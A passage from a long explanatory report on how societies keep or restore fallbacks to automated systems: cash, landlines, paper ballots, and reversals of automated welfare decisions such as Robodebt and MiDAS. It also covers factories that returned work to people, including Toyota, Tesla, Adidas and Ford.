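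Norway acted earlier, and since October 2024 customers there have had a clear right to pay up to 20,000 kroner in cash at most staffed places that sell to consumers. The justice minister argued that cash cannot serve as an emergency solution if nobody uses or accepts it in ordinary times. She was right that a payment system deteriorates when it isn't used. A shop with no change in the till and no arrangement for depositing cash cannot start accepting it as soon as a crisis begins.

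#### What happened when the power failed

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, in most places for many hours. Card terminals and cash machines stopped working. People who already had cash could buy food from shopkeepers willing to add up the bill on paper, but many others could not pay at all.

The blackout supports the case for keeping cash, but it also shows the limits of relying on shops and banks alone to do so. People could not withdraw money from the bank, so the only usable cash that day was what they had in their pockets and at home. Many shops also closed because they could not run their tills, lights or freezers, and a legal duty to accept cash would not have kept them open.

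Sweden had a smaller warning in the same year. Problems with machines run by Bankomat, its main cash machine operator, made cash much harder to get for several months, and there were few working alternatives, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). The banks still met their legal target for access to withdrawal points throughout. A target for having a cash machine within reach is easy to check, but it gives little idea of what would happen if all of one company's machines failed together.

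Sweden is also building a substitute for cash, card payments that work offline. An agreement on these payments took effect on the same day as the cash law, according to the *Payments Report 2026*. If they prove reliable, shops could keep selling food without cash when the network is down, as long as their terminals have power. Cash would then be less necessary as a fallback.

### Landlines

A traditional telephone gets its power from the exchange through a copper wire, so it can keep working during a power cut. A telephone plugged into an internet router stops working then unless the house has a battery. In November 2017, the British telecoms industry announced that it would close the old network, the public switched telephone network. BT, the largest operator, planned to finish by December 2025.

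Problems with telecare alarms forced a delay. Some of these buttons and pendants, which elderly and disabled people press to call for help, did not work reliably over the new lines. According to the consumer group Which?, two people whose devices had failed died in June and November 2023. Nobody has established that the failures caused the deaths. Comms Business reported that the government had no information on whether they contributed, and the company involved, Virgin Media O2, saw no reason to think they had.

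The government then asked telephone companies to stop moving customers against their will until they had protected customers who had alarms, as *BT and other UK telcos asked to stop forceful digital phoneline switchover* (2023) describes. BT moved its deadline to 31 January 2027, according to Silicon UK's *BT Extends Deadline For PSTN Switch To Digital Landlines*. This gave it another 13 months to find and help people who still relied on the old lines.

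Ofcom (2025), the regulator, fined Virgin Media £23.8 million and found that the company had not properly recorded which of its customers had telecare alarms. Virgin Media had also disconnected customers who did not respond to its messages, so their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre. It later searched its service records by hand and contacted 42,991 telecare customers.

Businesses had the same problem with their own lines. About a year before the deadline, more than 12,000 lift telephones still needed to move, according to ITPro's *Openreach wants enterprises to move quickly ahead of the PSTN switch-off*. Jackson (2026) reported in *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines yet to make digital* that Openreach, the BT company that runs most of the network, also warned about fire alarms, door systems and circuits that large organisations had never documented. An organisation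 may not find out everything that depends on an old system until it switches the system off.

By the end of November 2026, the industry had moved more than 96% of 35.2 million landlines off the analogue network, according to a minister's letter quoted in *Telecoms Minister urges UK providers to complete analogue phone switch-off safely* (Jackson, 2026). Openreach still plans to close its part of the network in January, while Virgin Media O2 and KCOM, a smaller Hull-based operator, will close theirs later in 2027. Households that miss the Openreach deadline will get a temporary, basic emergency service. Telephone companies will pay £35 a month plus tax for each of these lines, and businesses are not guaranteed the same protection, according to *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* (Jackson, 2026).

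The new arrangement is worse in a long power cut. ITPro notes that the backup batteries companies give vulnerable customers can last as little as an hour. *MP calls for landline switchover delay over rural power-cut risks* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that the Welsh MP Ben Lake asked for another delay in October 2026 because rural households could lose all contact during long outages.

But the old network would be a poor fallback even if Britain kept it. Manufacturers no longer make spare parts, so engineers repair it with parts from closed exchanges, according to the UK government's *Moving landlines to digital technologies*. The network had more than 2,600 major incidents in 2024/25. Better batteries and mobile coverage could help Lake's constituents more than keeping the copper network for a few more years.

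The government also has limited power over the decision. The networks' private owners decide when to replace them, and the safeguards for customers are voluntary charters, according to the UK government's *Telecommunications Modernisation*. Ofcom could fine Virgin Media for how it treated people, but no law requires the company to keep its copper network.

#### The American dispute

American states have tried harder to keep copper lines. In August 2025, California ordered AT&T to continue its basic landline service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the company's plan to end it for 184,000 Californians the following summer (Ruskin, 2026, *FCC Approves AT&T Plan to End Landline Service for 184,000 Californians*). In November the commission overrode the state's rules on retiring copper (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Preempts California Copper Retirement Rules*). California's regulator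 said it would consider its legal options (Hearn, 2026, *FCC Backs AT&T in Regulatory Battle with California over Aging Copper Networks*).

Opponents of the closure say that copper telephones are a lifeline in fires and storms. FCC Chairman Carr (2026) replies in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that one company alone reports spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a dwindling number of customers. Commissioner Gomez (2026) adds in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that copper is increasingly vulnerable to theft and natural disasters. Both sides could be right, since a copper line may keep working after the power fails in one storm and come down with its poles in the next. The two kinds of line therefore have to be compared by how often each fails in a particular place.

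### Why a little-used network is hard to keep

A telephone exchange costs nearly as much to run for 100 customers as for 1,000. If F is the yearly cost of keeping a network open and v is the extra cost of serving one user, each of n users must pay F/n + v to cover the total, so the charge per user rises as people leave.

Suppose a valley has 1,000 households and a telephone network that costs £100,000 a year to keep open, with no extra cost per user. If everyone subscribes, each household pays £100. Then a mobile mast is built, and half the households decide that a landline is no longer worth £100. The other 500 have to pay £200 each. At that price another 250 leave, which raises the bill to £400, and all but 50 households cancel. Those 50 would have to pay £2,000 each, which none of them is willing to do.

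The network may close even though the valley would be better off keeping it. Suppose that the last 50 households would each pay £400 a year for their line, and the other 950 would each pay £90 to know that a neighbour could call for help in a storm. Together they would pay £105,500, more than the network costs. But the 950 benefit from their neighbours' telephones without subscribing, so the company has no way to charge them. The valley could keep the network only through a tax, a levy on mobile bills or a law that makes the company bear the loss.

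Most of a fallback's value usually comes from the few days when something else fails, and much of it goes to people who don't use the fallback on other days. Sweden and Norway have dealt with this by making shops and banks maintain a service that many of their customers rarely use. California tried to do the same with AT&T.

Loran-C had this problem in an extreme form, because neither its users nor the users of GPS paid for the signals. A 2019 study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that losing GPS would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. If a backup prevented all of that loss, it would be worth $36 million a year even if the chance of a one-day GPS outage were only 4% a year. This calculation overstates the value of Loran-C, because a signal helps only people who own a receiver, and by 2010 few did. The government would have had to pay for the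 upgrade to eLoran and persuade telephone companies and power grid operators to buy the equipment.

Owners can also speed up the decline on purpose. Openreach doubled the rental price of its old lines in three steps in 2026. Its director James Lilley told ITPro that the company was passing on the rising cost of an obsolete network, while Openreach described the increases as a way to encourage telephone companies to move their customers. These reasons are compatible, because a company that wants to close a network has no reason to keep the last users' bills down.

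A shrinking network loses its suppliers as well as its users. A factory that makes exchange parts needs orders from many countries, so the combined decisions of several operators may close it. Taking parts from closed exchanges helps for a while, since each closure leaves fewer exchanges to repair and more spare parts, but only until the parts that fail most often run out everywhere. After that, a government that wanted its network back would have to pay someone to restart production, and it might be the only customer.

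### Which fallbacks survived

| Fallback | What happened to it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American paper ballots | Rebuilt with federal money | At least 95% of voters have a paper record |
| Dutch paper ballots | Rebuilt in less than two years | In use everywhere |
| Irish and German paper ballots | Never fully replaced | In use everywhere |
| Loran-C in the United States | Closed, and later required by law in a new form for timing | No replacement from the government |
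| Loran-C in South Korea | Kept and upgraded | Stations available for eLoran |
| Celestial navigation | Reinstated after about 17 years | Taught briefly |
| Cash in Sweden and Norway | Kept by law | In use, alongside offline cards in Sweden |
| British landlines | Replaced by internet telephones and batteries | Main closure due in January 2027 |
| Copper lines in California | Kept by the state until the federal government intervened | In dispute |

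The simplest explanation for this pattern is that paper voting needs little fixed equipment. Anyone can print a ballot, one polling station can use paper while the next uses computers, and a district can return to paper without waiting for others. Celestial navigation was also easy to bring back because it needs only a sextant, an almanac, a clock and someone to teach it. Loran-C, however, needed several transmitters working together to give a position, so Britain could no longer use it for positioning after its neighbours closed theirs.

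The old methods were also still in use elsewhere, which helped. Virginia could buy scanners from companies that already sold them to other states, and the Naval Academy could look to the Merchant Marine Academy. But this can't fully explain the Dutch case, since most of the Netherlands had stopped using paper. Paper voting returned quickly there because the procedure is so simple that poll workers could relearn it before an election.

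Another advantage of elections is that officials know when the next one is. Virginia had two months and the Dutch government had longer, and nobody needed to vote in the meantime. Virginia's restoration was quick, but it would still have taken much too long if officials had discovered the problem on the morning of the election. A power grid that loses its time signal may have only hours or days before its clocks drift too far.

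In the successful cases, an organisation had the duty, the authority and the money to restore the fallback. Cost alone does not predict which fallbacks come back. American states spent hundreds of millions of dollars on paper ballots, while the federal government saved $36 million a year by closing Loran-C and then did not pay for a replacement. Congress assigned the duty to replace it but did not provide the money, and the users who would benefit had been getting GPS for free. Louisiana is one of the few places without paper ballots, although the equipment is available and other states have paid for it.

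South Korea is an important exception because it did bring its navigation network back. A hostile neighbour kept jamming GPS, which made the need hard to dispute, and South Korea had kept its old stations. The United States could have done the same more cheaply before 2010 than it could now. Keeping the sites, towers and transmitters in working order costs money every year, but a government that does so avoids having to find land, build masts and recruit engineers all at once.

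#### What this means for AI systems

A function that an AI system has taken over may have both kinds of fallback. A benefit office's paper forms are like ballots, because the office can print them again in a week. Its local branches are more like the telephone system. A branch costs nearly as much to keep open for ten visitors a day as for a hundred, so the office will be under pressure to close it as more people apply online.

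Caseworker training, like a network, also depends on having enough users to share its fixed costs. A college needs teachers, realistic case files and an up-to-date curriculum whether it has 20 students or 200. If one county automates its decisions, its neighbours can keep the college open, and the county can retrain its staff there later. If all the counties in the region automate at about the same time, the college loses its students and closes, much as Britain lost its eLoran service when the French and Norwegian transmitters shut down. Each county might have been right that it could go back if the others kept using the college.

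American elections suggest a way to maintain such a fallback without running two complete systems. Scanners do nearly all the counting, but voters still mark or print paper ballots at every election, so the paper and procedures stay in use and the people who handle them stay in practice. A benefit office could similarly give caseworkers one claim in twenty to decide from beginning to end, without showing them the AI system's answer. This would mean slower decisions and extra salaries, but the office would have working forms, current manuals and some practised staff, and it would see every week how long a claim takes without the system.

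## What happened when governments switched off automated decision systems?

Welfare agencies in Australia and the US state of Michigan automated the search for people who owed benefit money. Both had to take decisions back from the software after accusing large numbers of people who owed nothing or had made an honest mistake. An agency can stop the automatic decisions, replace the software, rehire the staff or change the policy behind the system, but neither agency has clearly done all four.

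### Robodebt

The Australian government ran a scheme popularly known as "Robodebt" from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Each benefit payment depended on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only a total for each job, often for a whole year. The scheme compared these totals with the earnings people had reported. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, software spread the total evenly over the period, a method called income averaging, and calculated a debt.

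Suppose a woman has no income for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $600 in each (all amounts for Robodebt are in Australian dollars). She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Averaging her $26,000 in earnings over the year assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $200, she appears to have been entitled to only $200 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the $400 difference adds up to a debt of $5,200, although every payment she received was correct.

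Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but few such people need benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the method for a public inquiry, points out on Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

Officials used to ask employers for payroll records before deciding that somebody owed money. Under Robodebt, the people accused of owing money had to find the records themselves, which could mean payslips from as far back as 2010.

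#### From warning to repayment

In late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, government lawyers doubted that averaging was legal. Andrew Wilkie, a member of parliament, took constituents' complaints to ministers and the ombudsman in 2016, as he recalls in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023). The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of that year, but the government kept it going for almost three more years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases. But the government did not appeal these decisions, so no higher court ruled on the method and officials kept using it for everyone else.

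That changed when Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman with a debt of less than $3,000, took the government to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. About a week later it conceded her case, and the court declared that her debt had no legal basis.

By then the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government promised $721 million in refunds in May 2020 and started paying them that July. In 2021 a court approved a class action settlement that added $112 million in compensation.

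A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and its 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. The commission advised against a new compensation scheme, which it considered too complex, and preferred to raise benefits for everyone, SBS reported. The victims' lawyers returned to court with the commission's evidence of what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

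#### What Australia took back

Australia abolished the averaging rule but kept income checks automated, with better information, rather than going back to checking by hand. In December 2020 it changed the law so that earnings count in the fortnight when the employer pays them, and it began filling in people's income reports with data from employers' payroll software. With this data, it no longer needed to guess fortnightly earnings by averaging annual records.

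The older manual practice was not safe to return to. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that officials had for years unlawfully divided the income on a payslip between fortnights when the payslip's dates did not match the benefit period. This practice dated back to at least 2003, long before Robodebt.

The evidence on staffing is less clear. In late 2023 the government announced money for 3,000 more frontline staff at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits. But it wanted them to answer phones and clear a backlog of claims, so the number is little help in judging whether the agency rebuilt its capacity to investigate debts.

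### MiDAS

Michigan made the same mistake over a shorter period. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which handled unemployment claims and decided who had committed fraud. It checked for differences between claimants' and employers' reports. When an employer gave only a total for the quarter, MiDAS spread it over all 13 weeks.

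Bridge Magazine describes how this affected Kevin Grifka, an electrician who lost his job in February 2014. He had earned $9,407 that quarter, all of it before the layoff. Spread over 13 weeks, that came to about $724 a week, so it looked as if he had worked while claiming benefits. The state told him he owed nearly $13,000. Michigan's penalty for fraud was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take it from people's wages and tax refunds.

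According to Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, the older system had required a person to review each fraud accusation. Michigan removed that step deliberately. Bridge Michigan reported that auditors had complained that staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants, and that one aim of the project was to eliminate the need for more than 400 workers. The agency laid off about 400 people, a third of its workforce, a year before MiDAS started. Michigan's fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014.

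#### The halt and the review

Steve Gray, a law professor who represented claimants, says that people inside the agency told him in 2014 about problems with the computer's decisions but could not get their superiors to act. He warned publicly about "robo-fraud" in a July report by Michigan Public (2015). The agency stopped the fully automatic findings on 7 August 2015, according to Government Technology. The halt came about a year after the first known warnings, much sooner than in Australia.

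In May 2016 John Philo, a lawyer for claimants, disputed the halt, telling Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically. Officials maintained that a person now reviewed every case.

The state then began to recheck the old cases. It reviewed 22,427 automatic findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The well-known 93% figure covers only the first batch. For the full review, the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were reversed.

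Some people still owed money after their fraud findings were reversed. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. MiDAS did not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate fraud.

The full review also covered 22,589 cases that MiDAS had started and then passed to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of them. MiDAS may have passed on different kinds of cases from those it decided itself, so the gap between 85% and 44% is only a rough measure of how much the investigators helped. The error rate was still very high, much of it because of how wages were calculated. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of the reversals in cases reviewed by that May involved wages averaged over a quarter. Putting a person back into the process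 does little good if that person has to apply the same faulty rule.

At the end of 2016 the state legislature dealt with both problems. Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4982* (2016) forbids the agency to reduce benefits based on averaged quarterly wages. It also forbids the agency to find fraud solely because a computer flagged a discrepancy, so an employee has to examine the facts. Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *Unemp. Benefit Reduction; Penalties* (2016) warned that human oversight could bring significant continuing costs and would probably reduce the income from penalties, which paid for part of the unemployment agency's administration.

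#### Refunds and compensation

By August 2017, two years after the halt, the agency was refunding $20.8 million. Compensation for bankruptcies, lost homes and other harm took much longer. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued in 2015, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2017, ruling that they had missed the deadline. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let some of them continue. It ruled for the claimants again in July 2022, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after MiDAS stopped making automatic findings. About 3,000 people were due to share the money (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

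Even this did not undo every decision. People who had not appealed within 30 days could still have a "final" debt, even if they never saw the notice because the agency had sent it to an old address. Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency kept taking money from some of them.

#### Eleven more years of MiDAS

The state stopped using MiDAS to decide whether claimants had committed fraud but kept it for everything else. When the pandemic struck in 2020, MiDAS flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud, which froze payments for weeks or months. Gray, who was running the agency by then, told legislators that the system "shoots us in the foot" because its unnecessary flags produced more calls than his staff could answer. The agency asked the supplier for more than 150 changes that year, but he admitted that it could not replace the supplier before the contract ended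 that August.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) chose a new supplier in November 2022 and expected the new system to be working in 2025, according to *UIA awarded federal grant to fight fraud* (2023). Technical problems delayed the launch. The replacement, MiUI, went fully live on 9 November 2026, and the old system's website is now permanently offline, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). The agency ended the automatic findings about a year after the first warnings, then took another eleven years to replace the software.

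Michigan has not gone back to processing claims by hand. The state wants MiUI to automate routine work so that staff can concentrate on complicated claims, according to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026). This division of labour is sensible, but it requires staff who can handle complicated claims.

The agency rebuilt some of that capacity. Trained staff have made the fraud findings since 2015, and in 2017 the agency created an investigations division. But when the pandemic came, it had to hire temporary workers in a rush. WKAR's *State audit finds unemployment agency practices made it vulnerable to fraud* (2022) reports that auditors found the agency had not properly checked the backgrounds of more than 5,500 new workers. This shows how little reserve the agency had, but it does not prove that the earlier layoffs were to blame, because any agency would have needed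 extra people that year.

The software also continued to do much of the sorting. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 73% of them, partly by using rules in MiDAS. Michigan has people make the final accusation again, but it is not clear that the state has restored the workforce that used to do the rest of the work.

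### Horizon

The British Post Office still depends on Horizon, the branch accounting software behind its scandal. Fujitsu supplied the system, which was installed from 1999. Errors in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches. It also prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting.

Post Office branches were still using Horizon in 2025, 16 years after the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters. In that time, the Post Office largely stopped prosecuting around 2015, the High Court ruled in 2019 that Horizon's faults could cause false shortfalls, and Parliament cancelled most of the remaining convictions in May 2024. Compensation passed £1 billion in 2025.

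The Post Office has tried to replace Horizon. It abandoned a project with IBM in the mid-2010s, then started building a system of its own. The expected cost rose from £180 million to about £1.1 billion and the completion date slipped by years, so it decided to buy a system instead. In the meantime, it has repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract.

Horizon is harder to remove than Robodebt because the Post Office needs it every day. When Australia stopped raising debts from averages, the government lost revenue but nobody went without a service. If Horizon stopped, within hours about 11,500 branches would be unable to sell most products, take bank deposits or pay out cash properly. Each of these services connects to another organisation's computers, and a replacement has to reproduce every connection before Horizon can be switched off. Subpostmasters did their accounts on paper or with simpler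 software before Horizon, but the banks and government departments that use the branches now expect electronic records.

The Post Office also had less reason to replace Horizon quickly once the worst faults were gone. The High Court found the early versions far from reliable but considered the version in use since 2017 relatively robust. Subpostmasters were still reporting unexplained shortfalls in 2024, but the Post Office could reasonably fear that a rushed replacement would have more faults than the existing system.

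### Indiana and IBM

Indiana went further than the others in returning work to people. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract worth more than $1 billion for a group led by IBM to handle applications for food aid, medical cover and cash benefits. Until then, families had dealt with a caseworker in a local office who knew their file. The new system used call centres, online forms and scanned documents, and passed each task to whichever worker was free.

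Documents went missing, and the system recorded people who missed a call or a signature as failing to cooperate. From 2006 to 2008 the state refused more than a million applications, 54% more than in the previous three years. Governor Mitch Daniels, who had championed the contract, cancelled it in October 2009. The state sent caseworkers back to local offices, where people could meet them in person, but kept the call centres and electronic files.

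Daniels could act quickly because IBM's system had reached only 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, and the other 33 still had working offices that the state could copy. Many of the former state caseworkers were also still doing related work for the contractors. If the state had waited until every county had switched, it would have had to rebuild the local service without a working office to copy. The lawsuits over the contract lasted about ten years and ended with IBM owing the state $78 million, long after the caseworkers had returned.

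### What came back

| System | Decisions | Software | People | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Halted in 2019 | Income checks still automated | More frontline staff, mainly for other work | Averaging abolished |
| MiDAS | Returned to staff in 2015 | Replaced in November 2026 | Partly rebuilt | Averaging banned and penalties cut |
| Horizon | Prosecutions largely ended around 2015 | Kept, with a replacement delayed | No return to paper accounts | Convictions cancelled |
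| Indiana | Contract cancelled in 2009 | Partly kept | Caseworkers back in local offices | A mixture of old and new |

An optimist can read these cases as proof that democracies can undo automation. Judges and journalists exposed systems that officials had defended for years, the governments repaid large sums, and Michigan passed a law requiring a human decision. None of the four cases had passed the point where nobody could stop the harm.

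The pessimistic reading, which fits Michigan and the Post Office better, is that courts and inquiries remove a faulty rule several years late and leave the dependence on automation in place. Courts can rule that a debt is unlawful, but they rarely order an agency to train hundreds of caseworkers, and a claimant who wins a refund has no reason to ask for this. In Indiana, the only case with a substantial return to caseworkers, an elected governor made the decision, and the courts later settled only who owed money.

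Scandals are also a biased sample, because a system that an agency drops after a bad pilot seldom makes the news. *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), from Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, counted 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Early reversals may therefore be more common than the famous cases suggest. They may also be easier, since staff have had less time to leave.

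#### AI debris

In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) proposes the term "AI debris" for six things a withdrawn system leaves behind: lost trust, unclear responsibility, lost skills, contaminated records, procedures that still assume the system exists, and harm to people that nobody has put right. Each has a test. For lost skills, an auditor would ask whether staff could do the original task competently today without the system.

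Michigan had at least two of the other kinds. Its files still contained debts that MiDAS had created, and people were still paying them. Investigators also relied on averaged wages, which shows how a bad procedure can survive human involvement, although this happened while MiDAS was still running.

There is much less evidence for lost skills. One of Frimpong's two cases is a recruitment tool that Amazon abandoned after it learned to mark down women, and Frimpong acknowledges that no public record shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring. The other is a Dutch system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits, where the public record covers harm, trust and responsibility but not which skills officials still had. The paper relies on earlier research for its evidence on skills, including the study of the Finnish accountants who had forgotten a step.

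Frimpong recommends a withdrawal procedure in which an agency saves the system's decisions, tests its staff, corrects its records and names somebody responsible for what remains. Frimpong admits that an agency that did this would be collecting evidence against itself, so it is unlikely to volunteer. Frimpong therefore wants regulators or purchasing contracts to require the procedure, with some legal protection for officials who report failures honestly.

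### Rules and learned models

Robodebt and MiDAS applied simple rules that people had written. This made them easier to challenge than a learned model, which finds its own patterns in past cases. People could show with simple arithmetic why Robodebt's income averaging was wrong. Once a court had rejected the method, the government could search its records for every debt based on it and refund them together.

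From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the claims with high scores, but Amnesty International found that the model gave them no reason for a score. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the government resigned the following month. Strict benefit laws and harsh officials also caused much of the damage.

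A court could ban such a model from using nationality, but other details, such as a claimant's address or income, might lead it to select much the same families. To find everyone treated unfairly because of the model, the authority would need the exact version that scored each claim and the data it used at the time. If officials had also recorded the model's warnings as facts, a replacement trained on those records could learn the same mistake. However, an agency with good archives can run a learned model on thousands of test cases and measure its bias, which is much harder to do with a department of caseworkers.

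Replacing a learned model would also be different. Australian officials could replace averaged income with the figures on payslips, and Michigan's could ask employers for weekly wages, because the law specified what the correct answer depended on. A learned model may have taken over a judgement for which no formula exists, such as whether a child is at risk or a disabled person can work, and only a practised caseworker could take that judgement back.

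Robodebt was also easy to stop because an agency can leave a possible debt alone for months with little harm. If a court ruled that a system for assessing new claims was unlawful, however, the agency would need another way to decide who gets paid that week. In 2020, Michigan had no alternative to the system it already knew was faulty.

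## What happened when companies put people back in place of machines?

A company that regrets automating a job can often put people back without waiting for a court or a legislature. The clearest cases come from factories whose robots repeated fixed movements, so they are better evidence of how organisations reverse automation than of how AI behaves. Several recent reversals involve AI, but they are smaller than the headlines suggested.

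### Working by hand at Toyota

Mitsuru Kawai joined Toyota in 1963 and rose from the forging shop to its top management. He worried that automation had left younger workers pressing buttons on machines they did not understand, so he set up lines where people made parts by hand. By 2014, Toyota had added about 100 of these workspaces to its Japanese factories in three years, according to a Bloomberg article in the NZ Herald.

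Kawai wanted people to know the work well enough to improve the machines. Bork's *On being human* gives the example of welding the Land Cruiser's base. Kawai noticed that the robots' seams were too wide and had defects, so he stopped the whole robot line and had people weld by hand. They could see whether a gap was one millimetre wide or half a millimetre, and they used 10% less welding wire. The welders then programmed the robots themselves and put them back to work. Three people used to repair the robots' seams, but afterwards one was enough to check them.

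Toyota workers who hammered crankshafts by hand found ways to shorten the crankshaft production line by 96% and cut wasted material by about 10%. These figures are Toyota's own, and nobody compared them with results from a factory that redesigned its lines without hand work. It is still plausible that the hand work led to the improvements, because a welder can notice a varying gap that a robot's programmer never considered. Toyota has made it a general rule that people learn to do a job well by hand before they build a machine to do it.

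The hand lines are expensive for what they produce. Toyota UK's *TNGA explained* describes one that makes part of a van's transmission on equipment that Toyota shipped back from its old plant in Brazil. Kawai said it was 50% less efficient than a fully automated line. If that means each part costs twice as much, making 2% of all parts by hand would raise the total cost by only 2%.

Toyota never meant to get rid of its robots. In 2014, 760 of them took part in 96% of the production process at its Motomachi plant. A few hand lines could not replace them in a company that makes about 10 million vehicles a year. The hand lines preserve the knowledge to correct or redesign the machines, but that is only part of what a fallback requires.

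Toyota still keeps such lines. Toyota Times' *Nurturing People to Take on Challenges* (2024) describes a partly hand-operated line for teaching the company's production methods. Another, at the Kamigo engine plant, opened in 2013 to employ people whom Toyota had rehired after retirement age. It now also trains younger technicians, some of whom go on to build automated machines, according to Toyota Times' *The Kamigo Plant's Efforts to Connect History to the Next Generation* (2025).

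### Tesla and Adidas

Tesla went back to manual work during a crisis. It started making its Model 3 electric car in July 2017 and planned to automate production heavily. Fortune (2018) reported that by the end of March 2018 Tesla was making 2,020 cars a week, short of its target of 2,500. Chief executive Elon Musk said the company had already scrapped a "crazy complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work.

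Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2018 1Q* (2018) lists the other places where the company cut back automation: parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials around the factory, and two steps of final assembly. Some of the robots had been doing jobs that people can easily do by hand. One of them, apparently called Fluffer Bot, placed fibreglass mats on top of battery packs, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Q1 2018 Report* (2018). On 13 April Musk wrote on Twitter that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that the mistake was his (Fortune, 2018).

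Model 3 output reached 2,270 a week in April, according to CarAdvice's *Tesla expands on first quarter results* (2018). In the last week of June, Tesla made roughly 7,000 vehicles, of which just over 5,000 were Model 3s (Tesla, 2018). Model 3 production had grown about two and a half times in three months. Removing robots was only one reason, because Tesla also stopped production for upgrades and added an assembly line in a tent outside the factory. The final week was also an all-out effort to meet a target of 5,000.

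Tesla put people back in place of machines within a year of starting production, too soon for anyone to have forgotten how to assemble a car. Workers in the same factory were already building two other models, and a new recruit can learn to place a mat in minutes. The case is good evidence that a company can correct a bad decision quickly, but it offers little evidence about jobs that take years to learn.

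Adidas had even less to restore. It opened two small, highly automated shoe factories, called Speedfactories, in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta, to make shoes close to its customers and get new designs into shops faster. Each factory was supposed to make about 500,000 pairs a year. Adidas sold more than 400 million, so even at full output the two would have supplied about one pair in 400.

In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both Speedfactories by April 2020. Suppliers in Asia already made nearly all its shoes, with far more manual labour, and Adidas planned to use some of the Speedfactories' methods at two of them. It was giving up two expensive locations more than automation. Closing them was easy because the Asian factories had never stopped working. If Adidas had first moved half its production to Speedfactories and let its Asian suppliers close, it would have had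 to find new factories for 200 million pairs.

### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 many news outlets reported that Ford had replaced engineers with AI and then had to hire them back. Ford's managers did admit to relying too much on AI. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers* reports that Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, many of them former employees and others from suppliers.

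It is less clear how many people Ford took back. Ford (2026) reported "roughly 300" hires. In a later statement quoted in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz), the company said it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Some of the 350 had therefore never left, and none of these accounts gives the number of former employees who returned.

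There is also no good evidence that Ford originally dismissed the engineers because of AI. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) says that experienced people left before they could pass on what they knew, but that Poon was vague about why they left. Ford cut 3,000 white-collar employees in the summer of 2022 and several hundred more, mostly engineers, in June 2023. Michigan Public's *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost amid transition* (2023) attributes those cuts to high costs and the move to electric vehicles. Ford began hiring veteran engineers at about that time, so it may have dismissed some experienced engineers and recruited others in the same year.

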